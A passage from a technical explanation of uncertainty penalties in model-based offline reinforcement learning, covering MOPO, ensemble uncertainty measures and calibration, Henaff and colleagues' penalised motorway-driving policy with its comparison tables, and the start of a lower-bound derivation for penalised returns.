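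Later papers often describe MOPO's penalty as a measure of disagreement between the networks in its ensemble. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) says that MOPO relies on this disagreement, although it later gives the correct formula. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists MOPO among methods that measure epistemic uncertainty by the standard deviation of ensemble predictions. But the penalty depends on the spread that each network predicts, so it would stay small if three networks predicted completely different outcomes, each with a small spread.

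MOPO works better than this suggests, probably because it is usually tested on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots whose physics is deterministic. Benechehab and colleagues point out that all of a model's error in such tasks is epistemic. A network trained on them still predicts a spread, but the spread reflects how badly its predicted means fit the data.

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with one based on disagreement. On two standard tasks, the results were almost the same. They also created two harder tasks by changing the goal, so that a robot recorded while running had to jump, and one recorded running straight had to run at an angle. Average rewards on these tasks were 4,017 and 2,531 with MOPO's penalty, and 3,577 and 2,256 with the disagreement penalty. Those gaps are slightly smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs with the disagreement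 penalty, so they are weak evidence that either penalty is better.

### Testing estimates against the model's real errors

In their study of offline design choices, Lu and colleagues checked these measures directly against prediction error. They used D4RL data for two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, recorded from policies that range from random to expert.

In the first test, which measured transfer, they trained an ensemble on recordings of one policy and had it predict transitions from recordings of other policies. The second test used data produced by exploiting the model. They recorded rollouts in the model of the five most exploitative policies trained without a penalty. They then set the physics simulator to each imagined state, applied the same action, and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

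The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the squared prediction error. A value of 1 would mean the measure ranks transitions in exactly the same order as their error.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitative rollouts | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitative rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
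| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The last two measures did badly. Log-likelihood variance draws a next state from one member and measures how much that state's probability varies across the members. Leave-one-out divergence compares one member's whole predicted distribution with that of the others combined. Both depend on the exact shape of the predicted distributions. Lu and colleagues suggest that log-likelihood variance suits the smoother latent model it was designed for, and that leave-one-out divergence suits the smaller datasets of online learning.

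The other three measures performed similarly, with the pooled standard deviation slightly ahead. That lead may not carry over to driving. Including the predicted spread does no harm in a deterministic simulator, which has no real randomness, but on a motorway it would make busy traffic look unfamiliar, as in the example with the two roads.

On HalfCheetah, all three measures did worse on exploitative rollouts than on transferred data, so a test on transferred data can overstate how well a penalty will work. Even 0.61 may be too optimistic, because the policies in this test were trained without a penalty and had no incentive to find errors that the measures miss. Training with a penalty favours those errors, because they are the ones that still lower the total cost.

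The objective also depends on the size of a penalty, not its rank. The linear correlation between the pooled standard deviation and squared error was only 0.52 to 0.64 across the four tests, so two transitions with equally large errors could receive quite different penalties.

### Error and distance from the data

Many descriptions of the penalty, including Henaff and colleagues' own, treat it as a measure of how far a state lies from the training data. Lu and colleagues tested error and distance separately. Within a single rollout, the model's error tended to come in short spikes, after which predictions often became accurate again. They therefore checked how well each uncertainty measure detected the worst steps, defined either by prediction error or by distance from the nearest recorded state and action.

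The pooled standard deviation had a detection score of 0.90 for the tenth of steps with the largest errors and 0.79 for the tenth furthest from the data. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen step from the group gets a higher value than a randomly chosen step outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. For the most extreme hundredth, the scores were 0.93 by error and 0.90 by distance, but alarms for such rare steps were often false. The average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.25 for the hundredth with the largest errors.

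In one Hopper rollout, the model mispredicted some steps that closely resembled the recordings and accurately predicted others that were far from them. Depeweg and colleagues had seen something similar in a small simulated system where crossing one boundary sends the agent back to the start. Epistemic uncertainty was highest near that boundary, where the motion is hard to learn, although the data were scarcest in another corner. In their industrial benchmark, penalising distance to the nearest recorded state also gave a worse trade-off between bias and cost than penalising epistemic uncertainty.

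A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty can therefore still depart from the recordings. If the model has correctly learned how the car responds to steering, the policy can use a manoeuvre that no driver in the data tried. Lu and colleagues think this may be one reason model-based methods succeed in offline learning.

Low estimated uncertainty far from the data can mean that the model has generalised correctly or that it has missed a difference between the new input and familiar ones. The designer can't tell which from the estimate alone. Lu and colleagues point to feature collapse, where a network represents very different inputs in similar ways, so a strange manoeuvre can get the same confident prediction as a familiar one.

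### Longer rollouts with larger penalties

Lu and colleagues then used these results to tune MOPO. The original method set the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the horizon each to either 1 or 5. They tried a single setting on all 12 of their locomotion tasks, with the pooled standard deviation as the penalty, a horizon of 20, and a rule that adjusted $\lambda$ during training to keep the average weighted penalty near 1. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the average score rose from 34.2 to 49.0. Choosing the better of two such settings for each task raised the average to 57.8.

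They also ran an automatic search for each task over the measure, $\lambda$, the horizon and the number of models. This brought the average to 65.2, with statistically significant gains on 9 of the 12 tasks. The selected settings used the pooled standard deviation or its square in 9 tasks and MOPO's original measure in the other 3. They often had much longer horizons and larger penalties than the original settings. For Hopper with data from a half-trained policy, $\lambda$ was about 37 and the horizon 42, and the score rose from 17 to 69.

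Long rollouts train the policy on more of the situations that its own actions create, but they also include more errors. Typical error rose with the number of steps in nearly all the datasets. However, the error came in spikes, so a strong enough penalty could lower the scores of the bad steps while the policy still learned from the good ones around them.

These gains don't isolate the effect of a better uncertainty measure, since the horizon and penalty weight changed too. The search also scored its candidates in the real simulator, which a designer with only recordings can't do, so the single setting is a fairer guide to what such a designer could achieve.

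The number of models also matters. When a measure takes a maximum over the models, adding models can only raise it or leave it unchanged, so a $\lambda$ tuned for seven models may be too strong for twelve. The pooled standard deviation changed least with ensemble size, and no single size was best across robots and datasets.

### Why models can agree and all be wrong

In the lorry example, the model wrongly predicted that the gap would recover if the car held its speed. Seven networks trained on the same recordings could all make this mistake and predict a gap of about 24 metres after eight seconds. Their disagreement would then be close to zero, so the fatal plan would receive almost no penalty.

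Ensemble members usually differ only in their starting weights and in the order or selection of their training examples, so they have the same architecture, training method and gaps in their data. Several ReLU networks, for example, can all extrapolate in a straight line and underestimate the braking distance at high speed. Disagreement therefore detects only the errors that vary between members.

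*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that ensembles capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, and that this appears to be the larger part. This helps explain why ensembles often work. But ensembles measure how much trained networks differ, so they miss errors that all the networks share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) calls the uncertainty that ensembles miss "invisible" and includes these shared errors in it. In language models, the share that ensembles detect grew as the models got larger. It is an open question whether this also happens in models of motion.

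*Position* (2025) explains why such estimates are incomplete and describes an ensemble that was systematically wrong about a function with almost no noise. The members agreed, so estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low. They also missed the training points by similar amounts, so each network learned to predict a large spread, and the error appeared as aleatoric uncertainty. Measures that include the predicted spread can therefore detect an error that disagreement misses, which may be another reason they did well in Lu and colleagues' tests. They can do this only near the training data, however, because a network learns its spread from its training errors. No recording shows a driver holding speed into the back of a lorry, so the predicted spread for that case needn't be large either.

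### Is the estimate the right size?

An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions correctly by reliability and still be badly wrong about the size of their errors. An estimate is *calibrated* if the errors are as large as it implies. For example, if errors are normally distributed, the true value should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68 per cent of the time.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested the effect of sharing part of one network among ensemble members, using a published world model for robots. Replacing the members with independently trained networks roughly halved the overconfidence. But at a horizon of 100 steps the new ensemble was still overconfident by a factor of 5.2, and the truth fell within one standard deviation only 15 per cent of the time. Sharing a network accounts for at most the halving, because the independent networks also saw their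 data in different orders.

A constant scale error in the uncertainty estimates matters little for a penalty. If every estimate is five times too small, a $\lambda$ five times as large corrects it. A single $\lambda$ can't correct an error that changes with the horizon, because it will be too weak for some steps or too strong for others. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tried a separate multiplier for each horizon, which brought all the estimates within tolerance for the published model but only 17 of 36 for a model trained without the test episodes.

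Good calibration may matter more than having an ensemble. Benechehab and colleagues replaced MOPO's ensemble with a single network that predicts the next state's variables one at a time, using each to help predict the next. This lets it learn how variables are related, such as the sine and cosine of the same joint angle. With its predicted spread as the penalty, the network outperformed ensembles on D4RL, and the researchers concluded that single-step calibration is important for the final policy. But D4RL's robots are deterministic. In traffic, a single network's spread would also include the unpredictability of other drivers, and the designer would have no second model to help separate that from the network's own uncertainty.

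## A penalised driving policy and the same policy without the penalty

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun's motorway study is the clearest comparison of training with and without an uncertainty penalty. Their dropout estimate takes relatively little computation and has most of the weaknesses just described. Even so, adding the penalty raised the policy's success rate from zero to about seven in ten test drives.

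### Two earlier penalties

Two groups had already added a model's uncertainty to a controller's cost. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted a drone and a model car to learn to avoid obstacles without high-speed crashes along the way. Their network took a camera image and a planned sequence of commands and produced a score $f$, which the logistic function $L(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns into a probability of collision. They trained several copies on resampled data, applied dropout to each, and raised the average score in proportion to its spread:

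$$\tilde P = L\Big(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\Big).$$

If the scores average −4, for example, the predicted chance of a collision is about 2 per cent. With a standard deviation of 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the adjusted score is −1 and the chance rises to 27 per cent. The planner multiplied this probability by the square of the speed, so in unfamiliar surroundings the penalty became large for fast plans but stayed small for slow ones. The vehicle collected data as it moved and could speed up as the uncertainty fell.

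A penalty like this might work only because it makes the vehicle more cautious overall. Kahn and colleagues tested this by replacing the uncertainty term with a constant. In simulation, constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer but the drone much worse at its task. The uncertainty term gave a better trade-off because it changed with the drone's surroundings. In real-world tests, the drone crashed less with the penalty but ended up short of its target speed. The car had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as well as it did without the penalty, but each setting was run only twice.

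Kahn and colleagues' planner chose from a short fixed list, with 190 straight flights for the drone and 49 curves for the car. A policy trained by gradient descent has far more freedom to find the model's mistakes. Depeweg and colleagues trained policies this way and added to the expected cost the term

$$\sum_t \sqrt{\beta^2 V^{\text{epi}}_t + \gamma^2 V^{\text{alea}}_t},$$

where $V^{\text{epi}}_t$ and $V^{\text{alea}}_t$ are the epistemic and aleatoric variances of the cost at step $t$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are their weights. They penalised each step separately because this is stricter than penalising the spread of the total, in which a high cost at one step can cancel a low one at another.

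Their systems had only a few state variables. Henaff and colleagues applied the idea to predicted images, and penalised uncertainty about the whole next state instead of uncertainty about its cost. Their penalty therefore rises when the model is unsure about a car two lanes away, even if that car has no effect on the task cost.

### The recordings and the task cost

The US Federal Highway Administration published the recordings in 2006. Seven cameras on a 30-storey building had filmed a stretch of Interstate 80 near San Francisco that has six lanes and a slip road. The footage covers three 15-minute periods, during which the traffic went from free-flowing to congested, and contains 5,596 car trajectories. Henaff and colleagues used 80 per cent of them for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing. The cameras could not record pedals or steering wheels, so the researchers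 worked out each driver's actions from changes in the car's speed and direction.

The overhead image in each state is 117 by 24 pixels. Lane markings are red, other cars are green, and the controlled car is blue. Sobal, Canziani and colleagues (2022), in *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving*, used images of the same size and report that they cover 72.2 by 14.8 metres. The image therefore extends about 36 metres ahead of the car, so the lorry in the earlier example, at 40 metres, would be just outside it.

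Both parts of the task cost come from this image. For the proximity cost, Henaff and colleagues place a grid of weights over the controlled car. The grid is as wide as a lane, and its length grows with the car's speed. They multiply each weight by the green value of the pixel beneath it and take the largest result. The lane cost is computed the same way, using a grid the size of the car and the red values. A small change in a pixel produces a small change in the cost, so gradients can pass from the cost through the predicted image to the policy.

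### A model with more than one future

Henaff and colleagues first trained a deterministic model, which makes one prediction for each state and action. Its predicted images blurred after a few steps. If the driver ahead might move left or right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a blend of both, with a faint car in each lane.

They then continued training with the random vector $z$ as an extra input. During training, a second network $q_\phi$ looks at the true next state and proposes a distribution for $z$. The model minimises

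$$\big\| s_{t+1} - f_\theta(s_{1:t}, a_t, z_t) \big\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( q_\phi(z \mid s_{1:t}, s_{t+1}) \,\big\|\, p(z) \big).$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second measures how far the proposed distribution is from a fixed normal distribution $p(z)$, the prior. The second term matters because the true next state isn't available when the model predicts the future, so $z$ has to come from the prior. The model receives a history $s_{1:t}$, here the last 20 states, or two seconds of driving.

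The predicted images stayed sharp when $z$ was drawn at random. Henaff and colleagues kept the deterministic version for comparison and trained both versions with 10 per cent dropout in every layer.

### The objective and its normalisation

The policy $\pi_\psi$ receives the last 20 states and outputs a normal distribution over accelerations and changes of angle, from which an action is drawn at random. With the model's weights fixed, training solves

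$$\min_\psi \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \Big[ C(\hat s_i) + \lambda\, U(\hat s_i) \Big], \qquad \hat s_{i+1} = f_\theta(\hat s_i, a_i, z_i), \quad a_i \sim \pi_\psi(\hat s_i), \quad z_i \sim p(z).$$

If $\lambda = 0$, this is the unpenalised objective. The penalty $U$ starts from the dropout estimate described earlier, the summed variance of the model's outputs over the masks, written here as $U_{\text{raw}}$. This number is hard to use directly. Its scale depends on how many pixels there are, and its ordinary level changes as the rollout goes on. Henaff and colleagues therefore ran the model over the training set and computed the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the raw uncertainty for each rollout length $i$. The penalty is

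$$U(\hat s_i) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{U_{\text{raw}}(\hat s_i) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

Suppose that at step 10 the raw uncertainty on recorded driving averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2. A predicted state with a raw uncertainty of 3 has no penalty, one at 5 has $U = 0.5$, and one at 10 has $U = 3$. Henaff and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 throughout, so the state at 10 adds 1.5 to the objective.

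Where $U$ is zero, its gradient is also zero, so the policy can lower the task cost there without interference from the penalty. A penalty without this cut-off would keep pushing the policy towards the most predictable states, even among familiar ones. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ also lets a single $\lambda$ work for every step of the rollout. This doesn't calibrate the estimate, however, because $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ describe the uncertainty on recorded driving, not the size of the model's errors elsewhere. The cut-off is also fairly strict because it is set at the training-set average, which a good deal of ordinary driving slightly exceeds.

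### How the penalty reaches earlier actions

The gradient of the penalty passes back through the rollout just as the gradient of the task cost does. With $D_i$ again the derivative of the predicted state with respect to the policy's weights,

$$\frac{dU(\hat s_{i+1})}{d\psi} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial s} D_i + \frac{\partial U}{\partial a}\left( \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s} D_i + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \psi} \right).$$

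The first term again carries the effect of earlier actions. For example, a slight turn of the wheel may lead to a familiar state a tenth of a second later, but if the car keeps turning, after two seconds it will be across two lanes, in a position no recorded driver took. The uncertainty at that point produces a gradient that discourages the first turn. With a one-step objective, the policy would learn only from the first tenth of a second.

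Henaff and colleagues found that longer rollouts improved performance dramatically. This is compatible with the earlier point that longer rollouts contain more errors for the optimiser to exploit, because all the policies in this test were trained either with the uncertainty penalty or to match recorded trajectories. Both methods encourage a policy to stay where the model is reliable.

### Results with and without the penalty

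Henaff and colleagues tested a policy by having it control one car from the test set while all the other cars followed their recorded paths. The controlled car started at the beginning of the road segment at its recorded speed. It succeeded if it reached the end without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Total predicted task cost | 0.05 | 0.13 |
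| Uncertainty $U$ | 1081.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean distance travelled | 14.9 m | 168.8 m |
| Success rate | 0% | 73.5% |

The unpenalised policy met its objective of a low predicted task cost, which was less than half that of the penalised policy, but on the replayed road it crashed or left the road after about 15 metres. The penalty raises the predicted cost, so anyone comparing the two policies by predicted cost alone would choose the one that always fails.

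We can also ask how strong the penalty had to be. If the reported $U$ is the normalised value, the full objective at $\lambda = 0.5$ is about 541 for the unpenalised policy and 0.33 for the penalised one. The two would be equal at

$$\lambda = \frac{0.13 - 0.05}{1081.2 - 0.4} \approx 0.00007.$$

Even a tiny weight would therefore rank these two policies correctly. Training with such a weight might still fail, because the optimiser could find a third policy with moderate uncertainty and a falsely low cost. Henaff and colleagues report no results for other values of $\lambda$, so their study doesn't show how carefully a designer would have to choose it.

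The next table compares these results with those of the other methods. Henaff and colleagues trained each learned policy three times from different random starts, and each row gives the results at the rollout length that worked best.

| Controller | Model | Mean distance (m) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | – | 209.4 | 100.0 |
| No action (constant speed and direction) | – | 87.3 | 16.2 |
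| One-step imitation | – | 73.8 ± 7.9 | 7.3 ± 4.1 |
| Task cost only | deterministic | 11.9 ± 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Task cost only | stochastic | 17.1 ± 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Task cost and penalty | deterministic | 162.4 ± 2.8 | 69.1 ± 1.6 |
| Task cost and penalty | stochastic | 166.8 ± 2.4 | 71.8 ± 1.0 |
| Task cost and penalty | stochastic, with z-dropout | 171.2 ± 4.5 | 74.8 ± 3.0 |
| Expert matching | deterministic | 157.4 ± 0.7 | 63.7 ± 0.5 |
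| Expert matching | stochastic | 70.0 ± 8.0 | 4.6 ± 2.1 |

The two rows with a deterministic model differ only in the penalty, so they give the cleanest comparison. Adding the penalty raised the success rate from 0 to 69.1 per cent.

A car that does nothing travels several times as far as one with an unpenalised policy, so the unpenalised policy learns actions that are much worse than none. The result for the car that does nothing is also some evidence that the penalty does more than suppress large movements. A policy that hardly moved the controls would behave like that car, which succeeded on only 16.2 per cent of drives. A constant penalty like Kahn and colleagues' would have tested this more directly, but the study didn't include one.

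Making the model stochastic did not prevent exploitation. Without the penalty, the policy trained on it also failed every time. Randomness had helped in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, but they increased it until the exploits stopped working, whereas the driving model had only the randomness it had learned from traffic.

Expert matching is the strongest competitor to the penalty. It replaces both costs with the distance between each predicted state and the state that followed in the recording:

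$$\min_\psi \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big\| \hat s_i - s_i \big\| .$$

With the deterministic model, the expert-matching policy succeeded on 63.7 per cent of drives, only about five points fewer than the policy with the penalty. Much of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from staying close to what recorded drivers did over several steps. One-step imitation also copies recorded drivers, but it succeeded on only 7.3 per cent of drives, because it never trains on the results of its own small errors. Expert matching depends on the recorded drivers being good at the task, whereas the penalty needs only data on how cars move, and the task cost can specify behaviour that the drivers did not show.

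Ecosyste.ms' *pytorch-PPUU* (2024), which copies the documentation of the researchers' code, gives a success rate of 82.0 per cent for the policy they released. That is higher than any result in the original study but well below the human figure, which is 100 per cent by construction because the recorded drives contain no collisions. The other drivers were also making room for the car that the policy replaces when they were filmed.

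### What the unpenalised policy exploited

The unpenalised policy achieved a low predicted cost by leading the model to predict entirely black images, according to Canziani's 2020 lecture notes, *Prediction and Policy learning Under Uncertainty (PPUU)*. The proximity cost multiplies its weights by the image's green values, and the lane cost uses the red values in the same way. All of these values are zero in a black image, so both costs are zero, as if the car were on a road with no traffic to hit and no lane markings to cross.

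No action can remove the traffic from a motorway, and on the replayed road the same policy hit other cars or drove off the carriageway. The black images resemble the vanishing fireballs in Doom, because in both cases the controller had found inputs for which the model predicted that the source of the cost would disappear. The images are also very unlike anything in the recordings, where every image has lane markings. Different dropout masks gave very different predictions for these inputs, which is why the penalty worked so well here.

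The model might have made the same subtler error under every dropout mask, such as predicting that the car behind would always brake. The study shows that dropout can detect gross model failures, but it doesn't measure how many smaller errors the penalised policy still exploited. The policy's failures on about a quarter of test drives could come from such errors, from the task cost, or from how the test treats other cars.

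### A model that ignores the action

The penalty did not solve a problem with the stochastic model's random vector $z$. When a car turns slightly to the left, everything in its image rotates to the right. This changes many pixels, so predicting the rotation wrongly adds a lot to the squared error. The model should learn to predict the rotation from the steering action. But during training, $z$ comes from a network that receives the true next image, so $z$ can also encode the rotation. The model then learns to predict the rotation from $z$ and responds too little to the action.

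Henaff and colleagues gave the model a sequence of $z$ inferred from one recording and actions taken from another. In the predicted images, the car turned as it had in the recording that supplied $z$, whatever the actions were.

Such a model is poorly suited to training a policy. If the action hardly changes the prediction, $\partial f/\partial a$ is too small, and the policy receives little information about the effect of its steering. The penalty is unlikely to help, because masks of the same network can all take the turn from $z$, and their disagreement is then low even though the model is wrong about the effect of the action.

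The remedy, *z-dropout*, draws $z$ from the prior with a fixed probability during training, and otherwise from the proposed distribution. A $z$ drawn from the prior contains no information about the true next image, so the model can predict the turn only from the action. In the main results, z-dropout raised the success rate from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent, which is no more than the spread between training runs. The gain was larger in a separate experiment, from 63.6 to 72.1 per cent.

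The same experiment also included policies trained with $z$ inferred from recordings, where the leak is worst. Success fell to 19.2 per cent without z-dropout and 30.8 per cent with it. This probably explains why expert matching failed with the stochastic model. Expert matching has to use an inferred $z$ because it compares each prediction with one particular recorded future, and the inferred $z$ can produce the recorded turn whether or not the policy steers. Canziani's notes recommend removing $z$ for expert matching.

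### A cost that rewards slowing down

The task cost also caused a problem because the safe distance shrinks as the car slows down, so a policy can lower its proximity cost just by driving slowly. Henaff and colleagues found that the car could slow down too much and then try to speed up only when another car got close.

The model correctly predicts that a slower car has a lower proximity cost, and the task cost has no term for making progress. The uncertainty penalty doesn't discourage slow driving either, provided that slow driving is common in the recordings, as it is in congested traffic.

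They solved this by blocking part of the gradient. The proximity cost depends on the predicted image and the predicted speed, and they let the gradient pass only through the image. The policy could still lower the cost by moving away from other cars, but training no longer rewarded it for slowing down to shrink the safe distance. Training therefore no longer follows the true gradient of the stated objective. That objective still gives slow driving a lower cost, and the policy avoids driving slowly only because the gradient through speed is blocked.

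Sobal and colleagues later identified another flaw in the cost. It was no higher for leaving the motorway than for crossing a lane marking. They added a separate off-road cost and retrained the 2019 policy. Its crash rate stayed at about 25 per cent when the other cars replayed their recorded paths. When the other cars reacted, the rate fell from 7.3 to 2.1 per cent with one policy driving them and from 4.8 to 3.3 per cent with another.

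### Traffic that does not react

Replaying recorded traffic keeps the other cars' behaviour human, but those cars can't respond to what the policy does. If the policy leaves a gap that the original driver had closed, a car may move into it without braking. Henaff and colleagues acknowledged that this could cause crashes that would not happen on a real road. They still preferred replay to writing rules for the other drivers, which they thought would not reflect how varied human driving is.

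Sobal and colleagues measured how much this matters by letting trained policies drive the other cars. They compared the 2019 policy with three new controllers. All three use exact equations to update the controlled car's position from its speed and direction, and its speed from its acceleration, so the learned model has to predict only the surroundings. The table gives the percentage of drives that failed.

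| Controller | Replayed traffic | Traffic driven by the new policy | Traffic driven by the 2019 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 policy | 25.2 ± 3.0 | 9.5 ± 1.0 | 5.7 ± 2.6 |
| New policy, exact car motion | 15.1 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
| Planner, exact car motion | 25.4 ± 1.4 | 4.2 ± 1.1 | 3.3 ± 0.9 |
| Planner, exact car motion, traffic predicted separately | 13.2 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.6 |

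With reacting traffic, the 2019 policy failed on less than half as many drives, so many of its failures in the original test may be due to the replay. But the reacting cars are controlled by similar policies, which may drive better among one another than among human drivers. That would make the lower failure rates too optimistic.

The recordings also contain errors. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recreated four roads from the same collection, including Interstate 80, and mentions cars that stand still while their recorded speed is above zero. To avoid crashes caused by such errors, it used cars that follow a standard rule for keeping their distance instead of replaying the recorded ones. A version of that rule fitted to data drove the test car on all four roads without a crash. Traffic that reacts to the test car can therefore make the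 test so easy that it doesn't separate good controllers from adequate ones.

Henaff and colleagues' results all come from one stretch of motorway, and the test cars come from the same 45 minutes of footage as the training cars. The study does not test whether the penalty would work as well on a different road, where even careful driving might differ from the model's training data.

### Controllers that do without the penalty

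The later results also indicate when a controller needs the penalty. Replacing the learned car motion with exact equations cut the policy's failures in replayed traffic from 25.2 to 15.1 per cent. Unless the car hits something, the equations hold for any steering angle, including ones that no driver tried. They remove one source of model error, whereas a penalty only discourages the policy from relying on that error.

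The first planner in the table minimises the task cost through the learned model with no uncertainty penalty, because computing the penalty made each step impractically slow. It failed on 25.4 per cent of drives in replayed traffic, whereas the unpenalised policies of 2019 had failed on all of them. Two likely reasons are the exact equations and the planner's much smaller search. It starts each plan from zero action, looks two seconds ahead and takes only 11 gradient steps, so it has fewer chances to find a model error that makes the predicted cost too low. Sobal and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

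The last planner leaves the optimiser almost nothing to exploit. It predicts images of the surrounding traffic for the next three seconds, assuming the controlled car keeps its speed and direction. It then holds those images fixed while it searches for the best actions, using the exact equations to work out where the car would be in each image. No action can turn the images black, because the actions don't affect them. This planner had the lowest failure rate in replayed traffic, 13.2 per cent, with no uncertainty term in its cost.

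This planner can't predict how other drivers will respond to it. In replayed traffic they don't respond, so that test favours the planner. In traffic that reacts, the new policy did slightly better. The planner is also slow, taking about half a second to choose an action that lasts a tenth of a second, while a trained policy takes about a thousandth of a second. But when the car directly in front braked suddenly in one staged emergency, the planner was the only one of the four controllers that reacted in time.

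## The penalty as a lower bound on real performance

Henaff and colleagues' results show that a penalty can work, but not how large it has to be. Yu and colleagues showed for MOPO that if the penalty is at least as large as the harm the model's errors can do, a policy's penalised score in the model never exceeds its real score.

Such a bound would solve the problem of selection, which is that unbiased predictions become too optimistic once an optimiser picks the best of them. A bound that holds for every policy also holds for the one the optimiser picks, however many policies it compared.

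The derivation uses rewards, so higher numbers are better. $P$ denotes the real dynamics and $\hat P$ denotes the learned model. The *return* $\eta(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum of its rewards in the real system, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. $\hat\eta(\pi)$ is the same sum in the model. The *value* $V(s)$ is the policy's return in the real system when it starts from state $s$.

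### Splitting the gap into one-step errors

Suppose the policy runs in the model for $j$ steps and then continues in the real system. Call the expected return of this hybrid run $W_j$. Then $W_0$ is the real return, $W_\infty$ is the predicted one, and the gap between them is a sum in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \big(W_{j+1} - W_j\big).$$

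The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition, which comes from the real system in the first and from the model in the second. The effect of that transition is the difference it makes to the value of the next state:

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\big[V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Adding up these effects over a rollout in the model gives the *telescoping lemma*:

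$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This equation is exact. We can check it on the lorry example, using costs, eight steps and no discounting, and treating the gap as the whole state. The car holds its speed, so the real gap shrinks by 5 metres per step, while the model predicts that the gap recovers after reaching 20 metres.

| Steps in the model before switching | Gap after each step, in metres | Total cost |
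|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 35, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 35, 30, 25, 20, 21, 16, 11, 6 | 27 |
| 6 | 35, 30, 25, 20, 21, 22, 17, 12 | 11 |
| 7 | 35, 30, 25, 20, 21, 22, 23, 18 | 2 |
| 8 | 35, 30, 25, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 0 |

At each of the last four steps, the model predicts a gap 6 metres too large. These errors hide costs of 23, 16, 9 and 2, which add up to the full 50. The first error hides the most because it affects the cost of every later step.

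### Turning the errors into a penalty

Nobody can compute $G$ in practice, because it depends on the policy's value in the real system. Yu and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound that depends only on how far the model's prediction is from the truth. They give two main ways to do this.

The first assumes only that rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. No value can then be larger in size than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so

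$$|G(s,a)| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D(\hat P, P), \qquad D(\hat P,P) = \sup_{|f|\le 1} \big|\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[f]\big|.$$

Yu and colleagues call $D$ the total variation distance. Under this definition, $D$ ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the usual total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

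The second way assumes the value function is smooth, so that moving the state by one unit changes its value by at most $L$. Then $|G|$ is at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the system and the model are both deterministic, this is the distance between the predicted and true next states.

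Let $c$ be the multiplier from either version, and let $u(s,a)$ be an estimate that is never smaller than the corresponding distance. With $\lambda = \gamma c$, the lemma gives

$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] = \tilde\eta(\pi).$$

The right-hand side, $\tilde\eta(\pi)$, is the policy's return in the model when the reward is $r - \lambda u$. It is a lower bound on the real return.

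In the lorry example, changing the gap by one metre at the first step can change each of the eight costs by up to one, so $L = 8$. Even if the designer knew the model's errors exactly, the penalty would be $8 \times 6 = 48$ at each of the last four steps, or 192 in total. The real cost is 50. The penalty correctly rules out holding speed, but it overstates the cost almost fourfold because a single multiplier must cover the worst case at every step. The bound also penalises errors in both directions, although a planner can exploit only the optimistic ones.

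### How good the learned policy must be

A lower bound is worth little by itself, since a large enough penalty on everything would also provide one. Yu and colleagues' main theorem therefore compares the learned policy with the alternatives. Let

$$\epsilon_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

be the total uncertainty that a policy meets in the model, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

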